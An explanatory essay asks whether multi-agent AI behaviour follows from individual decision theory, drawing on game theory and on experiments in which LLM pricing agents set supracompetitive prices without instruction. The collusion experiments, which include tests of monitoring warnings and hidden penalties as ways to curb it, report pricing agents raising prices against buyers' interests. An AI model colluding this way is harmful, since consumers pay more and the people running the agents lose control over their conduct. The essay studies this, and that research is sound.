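# Whether the behaviour of multi-agent AI systems follows from each agent's decision theory or needs a separate theory

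## What the question asks

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents whose actions affect one another's results, such as agents that price goods, bid in auctions or split a job between them. Such systems can reach outcomes that nobody designed, such as prices that stay high, a team that fails to coordinate, or something that looks like a market. Decision theory is the account of how one agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. People disagree about how much of a multi-agent outcome it can explain. Each agent's way of deciding, plus a description of its surroundings, may be all the theory needed, or interaction may need a theory of its own.

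In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), set prices for two rival sellers. They told each agent to maximise its seller's long-run profit and to explore different pricing strategies. They did not tell the agents to cooperate, avoid price wars or punish a rival for charging less, and the agents could not exchange messages. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price, simulated customers bought, and each agent then saw both prices and its own sales and profit.

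When the researchers ran this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the price averaged 1.79 over the last 50 periods, on a unit cost of 1. Two sellers each maximising its own single-period profit would charge 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. Profit per firm was also in between, at 27.19, compared with 22.29 for the competing sellers and 33.75 under a single owner. Economists call a price above the one-period competitive level *supracompetitive*.

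Deriving that 1.79 from the two agents could mean different things to different people. One person might want a replay of the computation, and another a proof that rational sellers must end up at that price. A third might accept a forecast from tests of each agent alone, and a regulator might only care whether correcting the price means changing the agents or changing the market. Any of these is possible without the others, so they need separate terms.

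### The pricing game

Economists use the word *agent* broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* applies it to any entity with preferences, so a bee, a firm or a country can qualify. Engineers use it more narrowly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an LLM agent as a language model inside software that runs it in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. They use "plan" to describe a pattern of output, without implying human-like thought.

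*Utility* is a number representing how highly an agent ranks an outcome, and many economists take it to be whatever the agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. Instructing an LLM seller to maximise profit does not guarantee that profit is its utility in that sense.

The *environment* is everything else that affects the result, which here means customer demand, the unit cost, the number of sellers and what each agent gets to see. Much of the argument is about whether the rival is just another part of the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, since the person may see the kick coming and respond. A *game* is a situation in which at least one agent can do its best only by anticipating what others will do. The encyclopedia's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) specifies a game by listing the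 players, the actions available to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions. A *strategy* is a complete plan of play, which in a game with one simultaneous move is just an action.

Fish and colleagues let their agents choose from a range of prices. With only two prices, high and low, the game is small enough to solve by eye. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell, and the rival's second.

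| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Seller prices low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are round, but the pattern comes from the real set-up. In the experiment, a seller charging $p_1$ against a rival charging $p_2$ sells

$$q_1 = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units and earns $(p_1-1)\,q_1$. (The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither.) If both charge 1.92, each earns about 34. If both charge 1.47, each earns about 22. If one charges 1.47 against 1.92, it earns about 37 and leaves its rival about 12. That is the same ranking as 3, 1, 4 and 0. The table does lose something: with every price available, the best reply to 1.92 is about 1.66, so how far to undercut depends on the rival. In the two-price version the best reply never changes.

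To see why, take *expected utility*, the standard decision theory. It tells an agent to weight each payoff by the probability it gives to that outcome, add up, and choose the action with the largest total. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the rival prices high:

$$\text{high: } 0.6\times 3+0.4\times 0=1.8 \qquad \text{low: } 0.6\times 4+0.4\times 1=2.8$$

The 0.6 turns out not to matter. For any probability $p$, pricing high is worth $3p$ and pricing low is worth $4p+(1-p)=3p+1$, so low wins by exactly 1. An action that does better than another whatever the other players do *strictly dominates* it, and the loser is a *dominated* strategy. Low dominates high for both sellers. Both therefore price low and get 1 each, although pricing high together would have given them 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game of all. (The calculation assumes that the rival's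 price does not depend on the seller's own choice. Some decision theories reject that assumption when, say, both sellers run the same program.)

Both sellers choosing the low price is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. If one seller alone moved to the high price, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. In the full experiment, the one-round Nash equilibrium is the price of 1.47.

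The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually easy game, because neither seller has to know anything about the other to choose. Most games are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist David Kreps, in which two players get 10 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and neither option dominates. This raises a separate question about what the players must expect of each other before they can count on reaching either equilibrium.

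The LLM sellers also met more than once. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same round again and again, and a strategy can make today's price depend on yesterday's. Always pricing low is then no longer dominant. Suppose a rival prices high until someone undercuts it, then prices low from then on. Over ten rounds, a seller that always prices low earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13, while a seller that always prices high earns 30. Against a rival that always prices low, the same two strategies earn 10 and 0. Which strategy is better depends on how the rival would respond, so a price of 1.79 does not by itself show that any seller made a mistake, whatever the actual reason agents reach that price.

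### Four senses of "follows from"

Suppose someone wrote down everything about the two GPT-5.2 sellers and their market: the model's internal parameters, the prompts, the surrounding software, the demand formula, and the random draws that pick each word of output. Running this specification would produce the same price every time. *Determination* here means that a full specification of every agent and the environment fixes the outcome. The specification has to include the random draws because LLM agents behave differently from run to run under identical conditions. Without the draws, it fixes only the odds of each outcome. Determination is real but explains little, because getting the price from the specification means running the market and observing the result, which doesn't require a decision theory.

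Hardly anyone disputes that the agents, their environment and the random draws together fix how a multi-agent system behaves. Philosophers of social science have long debated a similar thesis, that facts about individuals fix the facts about groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* illustrates it with a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless some members change their beliefs or their relations to one another. Similarly, the average price in a market cannot move from 1.79 to 1.47 if every agent, the environment and the draws stay the same.

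In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Epstein describes the thesis that individuals fix the social facts as "almost universally accepted", then argues that it is false unless weakened until it amounts to physicalism, roughly the claim that the physical facts fix all the others. Determination as defined here already includes the environment, so his objection probably has little force against it. Most holists (people who think social science needs explanations in terms of groups) accept that individuals, sometimes together with material things, fix the social facts. They disagree with individualists about explanation. The current disagreement about AI agents likewise concerns the other three senses.

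Under *derivation from rationality*, the outcome follows if one can prove it from the game and the assumption that each agent is rational. In a single round of the pricing table, pricing high is a dominated strategy, and a rational agent never plays a dominated strategy, so both agents price low. Such a proof doesn't require running the agents or knowing how they are built.

The same argument does not settle the outcome of the repeated game. A rational seller replies as well as it can to what it believes about its rival, but rationality does not determine those beliefs. Always charging the low price is an equilibrium, and Fish and colleagues point to a large literature showing that strategies of reward and punishment can also sustain high prices in equilibrium. The premise that the agents are rational can also be false. In a market of four sellers all running a small GPT model, Lee (2026),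 in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, which lost the sellers money and is hard to reconcile with competent profit-maximising.

One could drop the premise and measure the agents instead. An outcome follows in the sense of *prediction from single-agent tests* if measurements of each agent alone are enough to forecast it. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4, the model in their original experiment, as a monopolist before giving it a competitor. In all three runs it found near-optimal prices within 100 periods, and from then on it captured 99% of the possible profit in 96% of periods. This is good evidence that the agent can set prices well, but much weaker evidence about what two such agents will do together.

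The same researchers compared two versions of the prompt, one that repeated the profit goal and one that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. When asked individually whether undercutting sells more, agents under each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. But when paired with copies of themselves, agents with the profit prompt charged markedly higher prices than agents with the other prompt. They charged less when they faced an agent with the other prompt, so a single measure of how high an agent prices would not have been accurate in both markets. A test that recorded how an agent responds to many different rivals might describe its pricing better.

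Lee's results suggest how much such a test would have to capture. He placed four models in four-seller markets, first same-model and then mixed, and ran every combination 20 times. In the same-model markets, Claude sellers captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. Yet mixed markets containing Claude were less collusive than the same-model markets of the models in them, although one would guess from Claude's 79% that adding it would raise prices. Claude opened lower than Gemini and followed its rivals down. Gemini opened highest, and mixed markets containing it were more collusive. Tests of one seller alone would provide less information than Lee had, because his same-model markets already tested sellers in groups.

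The remaining sense is the *level of intervention*, which concerns whether to look to the agents or to the structure around them when explaining an outcome and trying to change it. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried both kinds of intervention on pairs of DeepSeek sellers, using an index that is 0 at the one-round Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. With no intervention, the index was 0.57 under the prompt that favours high prices. Adding a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24. Subtracting expected damages from the profits of sellers that overcharged, without telling them the formula, lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that priced at random around the old Nash level lowered it to −0.37, measured against the lower Nash price of a market with such an entrant.

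So changing the payoffs or the market worked better than changing the instructions, though the experiment used only one model and seven runs per condition. The entrant also added competition, which would lower prices in most markets, collusive or not. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices fell below the one-round Nash level, close to cost, when a prompt told agents to avoid collusion without saying how. Most of the difference may be because this prompt directly forbade collusion, while the earlier instructions only told agents about monitoring.

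The factor that best explains an outcome can differ from the most useful one to change. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, accept that political outcomes result from individuals, but hold that a regularity calls for a group-level explanation when it survives changes in the individuals underneath. If prices stayed high whichever models were selling, the market would be the better explanation. Lee's results ranged from none to 79% in the same market, which counts against that explanation for the models he tried. Yet Garra's entrant lowered prices without any change to the agents, so changing the market's structure can be a good way to intervene even where the choice of model explains much of the variation.

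There are three views on these senses. The *individualist view* is that once we know each agent's decision theory, beliefs and environment, we need no further theory of a multi-agent system. The *game-theoretic view* is that explaining interaction also requires assumptions about what agents expect of one another, which no theory of individual choice supplies. The *collective view* is that models of the group or its structure are the best way to predict, explain or change some outcomes.

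## The view that individual decision theory is enough

The individualist view treats the acts of other agents as facts about an uncertain world. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, wrote that there is "no special concept of rationality" for decisions whose outcome depends on several agents, and classed other agents' acts with chance events and natural disasters. Another agent's utilities matter only as evidence of what it will do. A seller that knows what its rival wants, and thinks the rival is rational, can better predict the rival's price. Expected utility theory already covers a farmer unsure of the rain, and a seller unsure of its rival's price is in much the same position.

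Stalnaker thought that guessing what other agents will do could be difficult. Rain does not depend on what farmers are expected to do, but agents who take account of each other's deliberation can face complex reasoning about what would happen if they chose differently. On his view, that complexity belongs in the agent's beliefs, and the rule for choosing stays the same.

### A probability for what the others will do

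Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, had already turned this idea against much of game theory. Their target was the search for *solution concepts*, rules that pick out the outcomes rational players should reach in any given game. Nash equilibrium is the best known. Their argument has four premises:

1. A player is uncertain about what the others will do, and can express this as a probability for each thing they might do.
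2. A rational player chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given those probabilities.
3. In a game played once, the player's other opinions about its opponents matter only through those probabilities.
4. No rule of rationality fixes what the probabilities should be. Whether a rival is rational, or believes the player to be rational, is a question of fact.

If all four are true, a rational player need not play its part in a Nash equilibrium. It will do so if it expects the others to play theirs, and otherwise it may have good reason not to.

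The third premise sounds stronger than it is. Say a seller thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its rival is a careful profit-maximiser, which would price high with probability 0.2, and a 0.3 chance that it is a crude program, which would price high with probability 0.9. The overall chance of a high price is

$$0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.9=0.41$$

Another seller might get to 0.41 from old sales records, with no theory of its rival. If the two have the same payoffs and play once, they should do the same thing.

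The philosopher Isaac Levi later drew attention to the fourth premise in a comment on Kadane and Larkey. Bayesian rationality requires a player to hold beliefs as probabilities and to maximise expected utility, but it has no norm for how the player should form probabilities about other players' choices. The player should use whatever it knows about their past behaviour.

Played once, the pricing table doesn't test any of this, because the low price wins whatever the seller believes. Ten rounds are more interesting. Suppose the seller is sure that it faces one of the two rivals from the earlier ten-round example: the one that punishes undercutting (a punisher, for short) or the one that always prices low. The seller's total over the ten rounds is:

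| Seller's strategy | Against a punisher | Against a rival that always prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 13 | 10 |
| Always high | 30 | 0 |
| High first, then copy the rival's last price | 30 | 9 |

If $p$ is the probability that the rival is a punisher, copying is worth $30p+9(1-p)=9+21p$ and always pricing low is worth $10+3p$. Copying is better whenever $p$ is above 1/18. So a seller needs only a slight suspicion that its rival punishes undercutting to make a high opening price worthwhile. Two sellers with that suspicion will both open high, copy each other and earn 30 each. Two sellers without it will price low throughout and earn 10 each. All four are maximising expected utility, and the high price in the first market needs no theory beyond the sellers' beliefs and payoffs. (Whether the GPT-5.2 sellers had anything like these beliefs is another matter.)

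The probabilities in this example are about whole strategies, because today's price can change what the rival does tomorrow. That is presumably why Kadane and Larkey thought that the difference between single and repeated play mattered more than it does in conventional game theory, and that the number of players mattered less.

Rational players can also fail to reach an equilibrium. In Kreps's game, both players get 10 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who thinks the other will choose the first option with probability $p$ should choose it too if $10p>1-p$, or $p>1/11$. Suppose one player puts $p$ at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.05. The first player chooses the first option, the second player chooses the second, and they get nothing. Either would have gained by switching, so this is not a Nash equilibrium,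 but each player chose rationally given what it believed.

The game theorist John Harsanyi objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this approach ignores the information that players expect each other to be rational. The individualists had themselves examined how useful that information is.

### What believing in each other's rationality adds

The philosopher Spohn (1982) defended the same position in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. He thought game theory was "decision theory about special decision makers", whereas textbooks usually present decision theory as the one-player case of game theory. On his view, we often treat other people as things that behave in fairly regular ways, like traffic or the weather. Game theory starts when a player instead treats the others as decision-makers and tries to work out their choices from what they want and believe.

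He then asked how far a player can get by doing this. Suppose both players are rational and know the payoffs, each is certain that the other is rational and knows them, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each can then cross out the other's dominated strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and continue. Spohn gave a four-by-four game that this reasoning solves completely in five steps. He also gave a three-by-three game, which he called typical, where the first step removes nothing, so no later step can either. The first step also removes nothing in Kreps's game.

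According to a well-known argument, rational players must end up in equilibrium. If a correct theory of games named one rational choice for each player, the players could use the theory to work out what the others would do, and only equilibrium choices would still look best to them. Spohn accepted this reasoning but pointed out that it requires a correct theory that names only one rational choice for every player, and perhaps there is no such theory.

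Spohn could recover equilibrium by also assuming that each player knows the other's probabilities. In Kreps's game, a player who knows that the other is working with 0.05 can tell that the other will choose the second option, and so can't keep using a probability of 0.5. When both players know each other's beliefs, only beliefs that form an equilibrium are tenable, though it may be the worse equilibrium, where each player gets 1. But Spohn admitted that he couldn't justify this assumption as naturally as the others. It is often safe to assume that an opponent wants to win money, but much less safe to assume that one knows the opponent's exact probabilities.

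Spohn also rejected Harsanyi's claim that the payoffs determine what rational players will expect. He argued that a belief is rational only relative to some evidence, and that in most games, knowing the payoffs and that everyone is rational is not enough evidence to settle on one set of expectations. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this, because philosophers have no agreed account of rational belief.

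The view's own defenders concede that the outcome of most games does not follow from the payoffs and the players' rationality. They think predicting it also requires information about the particular players, which no theory could supply. This position is more attractive for software than for people, because a researcher can run the same LLM seller hundreds of times against chosen rivals and record what it does. However, it means the theory can predict little about two new agents that have never met.

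### Explaining bad outcomes

Social scientists were arguing for a similar view long before anyone applied it to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces the doctrine to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that we explain a social phenomenon by showing how it results from individual actions, and explain those actions by what the people were thinking. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, quotes the political theorist Jon Elster's claim that all social phenomena are "in principle explicable in ways that only involve individuals", meaning their properties, goals, beliefs and actions.

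Elster called the doctrine trivially true, but he used it to get substantial results. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he criticized attempts to explain things by the class interests they serve, such as the claim that capitalists keep people unemployed to hold wages down. Suppose each of ten firms can hire an extra worker, who earns that firm 5 but pushes up wages enough to cost every firm 1. A firm that hires is 4 better off, whatever the others do. If all ten hire, each earns 5 but loses 10, leaving it 5 worse off. Each firm therefore has a reason to hire, even though unemployment would serve the firms as a group.

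This is the prisoner's dilemma with ten firms in place of two sellers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interest in methodological individualism was fading until social scientists took up game theory in the 1980s, and it revived mainly because of the prisoner's dilemma. People already knew of cases where a shared interest fails to produce action. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson had shown that members of a large group often do best by letting others promote its interests. The prisoner's dilemma provided one simple model for all these cases and showed how common they were likely to be.

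The same standard of explanation applies to AI sellers. Both sellers in the pricing table would benefit if both charged the high price, but this doesn't explain why they would, since each gains by undercutting. To explain high prices, one has to identify what stops the sellers from undercutting, such as the expectation of being punished in later rounds. When both charge the low price and get 1 each instead of 3, their individual incentives fully explain the result, without a theory of the pair. A bad outcome that nobody wanted is therefore no argument against the individualist view, which explains many such outcomes rather well.

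Good outcomes that nobody planned can arise in the same way. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a path through a wood. Each walker takes the easiest route and flattens it a little, which makes the next walker more likely to take it, and eventually a path forms.

Methodological individualism is weaker than two claims people confuse with it. One is *atomism*, the idea that we could fully describe each person's psychology before they interact with anyone, and deduce from it what happens when they meet. This is close to the idea that single-agent tests can predict how agents behave together. A methodological individualist can accept that agents behave differently around others, so if solo tests fail to forecast a market, that is evidence against atomism but not against Elster's doctrine.

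The other claim is that individuals maximise expected utility. Elster tended to treat this as part of explaining society through individual actions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such explanations don't require it. For example, one could explain the losses of Lee's four GPT sellers by what each did in response to the others' prices, without treating any of them as a maximiser.

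Looking only at individuals can also mislead. If a tenth of a population loses its religious faith every year and another tenth finds it, the number of believers stays the same even though many people change their beliefs. Someone who interviewed the converts might expect the total to change, while someone who saw only the steady total might wrongly conclude that people rarely change their minds. The facts about individuals do determine the total, but one has to add them up to see it.

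### Can aligned agents sort out cooperation themselves?

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want, the individualist view has become a view about what to work on. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued for a version of it in 2021, in response to Andrew Critch's stories of automated companies that end up destroying humanity through competition. She thought the failures looked like ordinary misalignment, because the systems were not serving their own users and owners. She granted that several aligned systems with different users might still interfere with each other, as herders do when they overgraze a common pasture, and that designing the systems differently might prevent this.

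But she doubted that humans would have to design cooperative systems themselves. If we can align one system with one user, we can ask that system to work out how to build them. Uncooperative systems would also have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance of their peers doing the same. Cooperation might then reduce to aligning single systems. Kosoy called this plausible and said that it needed more research.

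The incentive can be reconstructed from one round of the pricing table. Here, a cooperative seller prices high when it recognises another cooperative seller, and low otherwise. A seller that converts still gets 1 if the rival stays uncooperative, and gets 3 instead of 1 if the rival converts too. If the rival converts with probability $p$, the expected gain from converting is $2p$, which is positive for any $p > 0$.

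That assumes perfect recognition. Suppose instead that a converted seller mistakes an uncooperative rival for a cooperative one with probability $q$, and so gets 0 where it would have had 1. The expected gain falls to

$$2p-(1-p)q$$

When $p$ is 0.01, an error rate of just over 2% eliminates it. So a small chance of cooperation is enough only if the systems can inspect each other very reliably. Critch allowed that a very well aligned system that can modify itself might restructure itself to be more visibly beneficial and fair, which would help.

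Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), argued that we cannot safely leave this to the systems. He drew an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were aligned with human values, but they still came close to it. He thought that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would not necessarily have done better.

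His reason is that many bargaining problems have more than one good solution. Take two agents that must settle on agreement A or agreement B, with these invented payoffs:

| | Second agent insists on A | Second agent insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent insists on A | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First agent insists on B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

A has the larger total and B is more equal. Both are reasonable, and both are better than nothing. If each agent thinks the other equally likely to insist on either, the first does best by insisting on A (worth 3 on average, against 1.5 for B) and the second by insisting on B (worth 1.5, against 1 for A), so they get nothing. Recognising each other as cooperative would not help, because they disagree about which outcome counts as cooperating. Kosoy's incentive works well in the prisoner's dilemma because there is only one cooperative outcome to convert to.

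An agent could avoid this by accepting any agreement offered, but then others would exploit it. Torges expected some agents to commit instead to refusing offers they considered unfair, either because training rewarded it or because they had learned it from people. People differ in this respect. He cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% of the sum among Western university students, and from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

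Agents may also start from different beliefs about each other. One may regard its own threat as credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Torges observed that many starting beliefs are reasonable and that no rule of individual rationality selects one. Levi had made the same point, which Kadane and Larkey took to mean that a player need not follow solution concepts. Torges concluded from it that two rational, well-meaning systems may fight.

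The systems could try to agree on a fair procedure first. But each procedure favours one side, so choosing one is another bargaining problem, and Torges saw "incompatibility problems all the way down". He conceded that sufficiently reasonable agents might reach principles both could accept through discussion, but he saw no guarantee that development would select for such agents. He thought human developers had a better chance, mainly because they know less. Developers who can't tell which arrangement will favour them have little to fight over and a strong shared interest in avoiding disaster.

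This shows that failure is possible, but not that it is likely. In practice the regress can stop early. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 4.5 to the first agent and 2.5 to the second, and each should prefer that to nothing, unless its designers built it to refuse anything under 3. Torges also noted that if one developer visibly commits first, the other does best by going along. This should work for AI systems too, though it fails when both rush to commit at once.

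Kosoy's argument also depends on timing, because an owner has to ask for a cooperative design before the system has bound itself to something incompatible. A capable, aligned system would probably warn its owner of a coming conflict, and the owners could then slow down or negotiate. But a system that is excellent at most tasks might be poor at judging an opponent's resolve, and its owner might trust its judgment there because of its record elsewhere. Delegation looks promising where one cooperative outcome is clearly best and the systems can inspect each other. Where several outcomes compete, Torges seems right that relying on delegation would be unwise.

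An individualist can explain most of this. Starting beliefs and standards of fairness belong to particular agents, and once we know them we can derive the failure in the table above from expected utility alone. The difficulty is in deciding where to intervene, because whether two systems are compatible depends on both, and a developer can't establish it by examining either one alone. Torges points to a case in which the same training procedure, started from different random values, produced agents with incompatible ways of deciding. Among other things, he suggests that laboratories let their systems interact in shared training environments or tournaments before deploying them.

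## The view that games need assumptions beyond individual rationality

In his 1982 reply to Kadane and Larkey, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi objected that they ignored the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He described solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium as attempts to work out what acting rationally means given that expectation. He added that these concepts can help even players who have doubts about each other, because they suggest what it would be reasonable to expect.

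The strength of this reply depends on how much one can deduce from that information. Over the next thirteen years, game theorists worked out most of what can be deduced, and it is less than Harsanyi needed. Their results are the main support for the game-theoretic view. They concern what can be derived from rationality, so they leave open whether a full description of the agents determines the outcome, and whether one could predict it by testing each agent.

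### How far belief in each other's rationality goes

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently developed the idea of rationalizability. Bernheim assumed that players treat each other's choices as uncertain events, and that it is *common knowledge* that they all maximise expected utility, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (With belief in place of knowledge, this is *common belief in rationality*.) A strategy is *rationalizable* if a player can defend it with beliefs that fit these assumptions. It must be a best reply to some belief about the opponent, and that belief may give positive probability only to strategies the opponent could defend in the same way.

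In a two-player game, the rationalizable strategies are the ones left after deleting dominated strategies again and again, as Spohn's players did. Here is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Playing right gives the column player 0 in every row, and playing left always gives more, so a rational column player never plays right. A row player who believes this can ignore the right-hand column. Bottom then always gives the row player 0, while top gives at least 1, so the row player rules out bottom. No further strategies can be eliminated this way, which leaves four outcomes. Both players get 3 in two of them and 1 in the other two.

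The result holds in both directions. Rational players with common belief in rationality choose only strategies that survive the deletions. And for any combination of surviving strategies, one can describe players with common belief in rationality who would choose it. The second half is the awkward one for Harsanyi, because it means that nobody can get a narrower prediction out of the same information by reasoning harder. (Bernheim and Pearce required a player to treat the others' choices as independent of one another. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, also studied what happens without this requirement, which can make more strategies rationalizable when there are three or more players.)

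In some games, no strategy can be deleted. Suppose two agents need to exchange results, and each must pick file format X or Y. They don't care which format they use, as long as they both pick the same one.

| | Second agent picks X | Second agent picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent picks Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither format dominates the other, so both are rationalizable, and all four outcomes are possible. Suppose the first agent is certain that everyone regards X as the standard, while the second is certain that everyone regards Y as the standard. The first picks X and expects the second to do the same, because it thinks the second expects X from it, and so on. The second reasons the same way about Y. Both agents are rational and have common belief in rationality, but they choose different formats and get nothing.

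Neither of these two agents doubts the other's reasoning, whereas such doubts might have explained the same kind of failure in Kreps's game earlier. Each agent is mistaken only about which format the other expects. They could also mismatch without any false beliefs. If each gives both formats a probability of 0.5, either choice has an expected value of 0.5, so both choices are rational and the agents may choose different formats.

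Even when a game has only one equilibrium, individual rationality does not guarantee that players will choose it. Bernheim described a game with four strategies per player whose only Nash equilibrium pays each player 3. Each player can also justify two other strategies through an endless loop of guesses about the opponent's guesses. If both kept to those strategies and outguessed each other equally often, they would average 3.5, more than the equilibrium pays. Bernheim concluded that the assumption of Nash play "arises from certain restrictions on agents' expectations", which may be plausible in one game and not in another.

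### What Nash equilibrium requires

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) set out which restrictions are enough. They call the probabilities a player assigns to what the others will do its *conjecture*. A player knows something, in their sense, if it gives it probability 1. Something is *mutual knowledge* if every player knows it, even if they don't know that the others know. Players have a *common prior* if any differences between their probabilities come only from differences in their information.

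Under the following conditions, the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium:

| | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's payoffs | mutual knowledge | mutual knowledge |
| Everyone's rationality | mutual knowledge | mutual knowledge |
| Everyone's conjectures | mutual knowledge | common knowledge |
| Common prior | not needed | needed |

The proof for two players starts with any action of the second player to which the first gives positive probability. The first player knows the second's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the second is rational, so that action must be a best reply to the second's conjecture. The same is true with the players swapped. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. With more players, two of them might disagree about a third, and the extra conditions rule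 this out.

Only one row of the table is about rationality, and it requires less than common knowledge of it. The payoffs are part of the game's description. Known conjectures and a common prior are assumptions about what the players expect, and being rational doesn't guarantee either. Aumann and Brandenburger gave a precise form of Spohn's assumption that players know each other's probabilities. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can always reach an equilibrium by accident. But they gave examples showing that equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if one drops any of the conditions or weakens it much.

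One of these examples shows why three players need a common prior. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if they match, the second if they don't. A third player can bet on a match, which pays 3 if they match and 0 otherwise, or take a sure 2. In the only equilibrium, heads and tails are equally likely for each of the first two, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the 2. But if the third player thinks the other two are each equally likely to choose heads or tails and will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25, so the third player makes it. Everyone is rational, everyone's conjectures are common knowledge, and they all agree on the odds for each player's individual choice. The outcome is still not an equilibrium, because the third player believes the choices are correlated and the other two do not, and no difference in information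 explains the disagreement.

Assuming that players know each other's conjectures is also demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger suggested that a car buyer might know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her, though they didn't want to make too much of this. Critics wonder how players could form such accurate beliefs without seeing each other's choices. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a shared history or culture could supply them, particularly in coordination games. That seems right for people who grew up with the same conventions, but it doesn't assure us that two agents that have never met would have accurate beliefs about each other.

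### What a common prior adds

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, had earlier defended a broader kind of equilibrium without assuming known conjectures. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players' choices may depend on related signals. His example is the game of chicken, where each player can yield or push on:

| | Second player yields | Second player pushes on |
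|---|---|---|
| First player yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First player pushes on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player its own part. A player who hears "push on" knows that the other heard "yield", and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either, so

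$$\text{obeying: } \tfrac12\times 6+\tfrac12\times 2=4 \qquad \text{disobeying: } \tfrac12\times 7+\tfrac12\times 0=3.5$$

Neither player gains by disobeying, and each gets 5 on average. The only Nash equilibrium that treats them alike pays each about 4.67.

Aumann proved that rational players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. He assumed that they start with a common prior over every possible state of the world, including what each of them will do, and then learn different things. If each player maximises expected utility whatever it learns, the probabilities of the outcomes form a correlated equilibrium. He therefore called equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian approach, which critics such as Kadane and Larkey had used to argue against equilibrium.

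But much depends on the common prior. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) compares the main results, all of which assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If the players may have different priors, the result is the set of rationalizable strategies. If they share a common prior, the result is correlated equilibrium, and if that prior also treats their choices as independent, it is Nash equilibrium.

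The file-format game shows how much difference this makes. Write $p_{XY}$ for the prior probability that the first agent picks X and the second picks Y, and so on. If the first agent picks X, it must think the second at least as likely to pick X as Y, so $p_{XY}\le p_{XX}$. For the same reason, $p_{YX}\le p_{YY}$. Adding these together gives

$$p_{XY}+p_{YX}\;\le\; p_{XX}+p_{YY}$$

so, by the common prior, the chance of a mismatch is at most one half. Without a common prior, the agents can be certain to mismatch, as they were when each was sure of a different standard. A common prior therefore limits this failure but doesn't prevent it.

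Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. Two copies of one language model might come close to sharing a prior, if they have beliefs in the relevant sense at all, but there is less reason to expect this of agents from rival developers.

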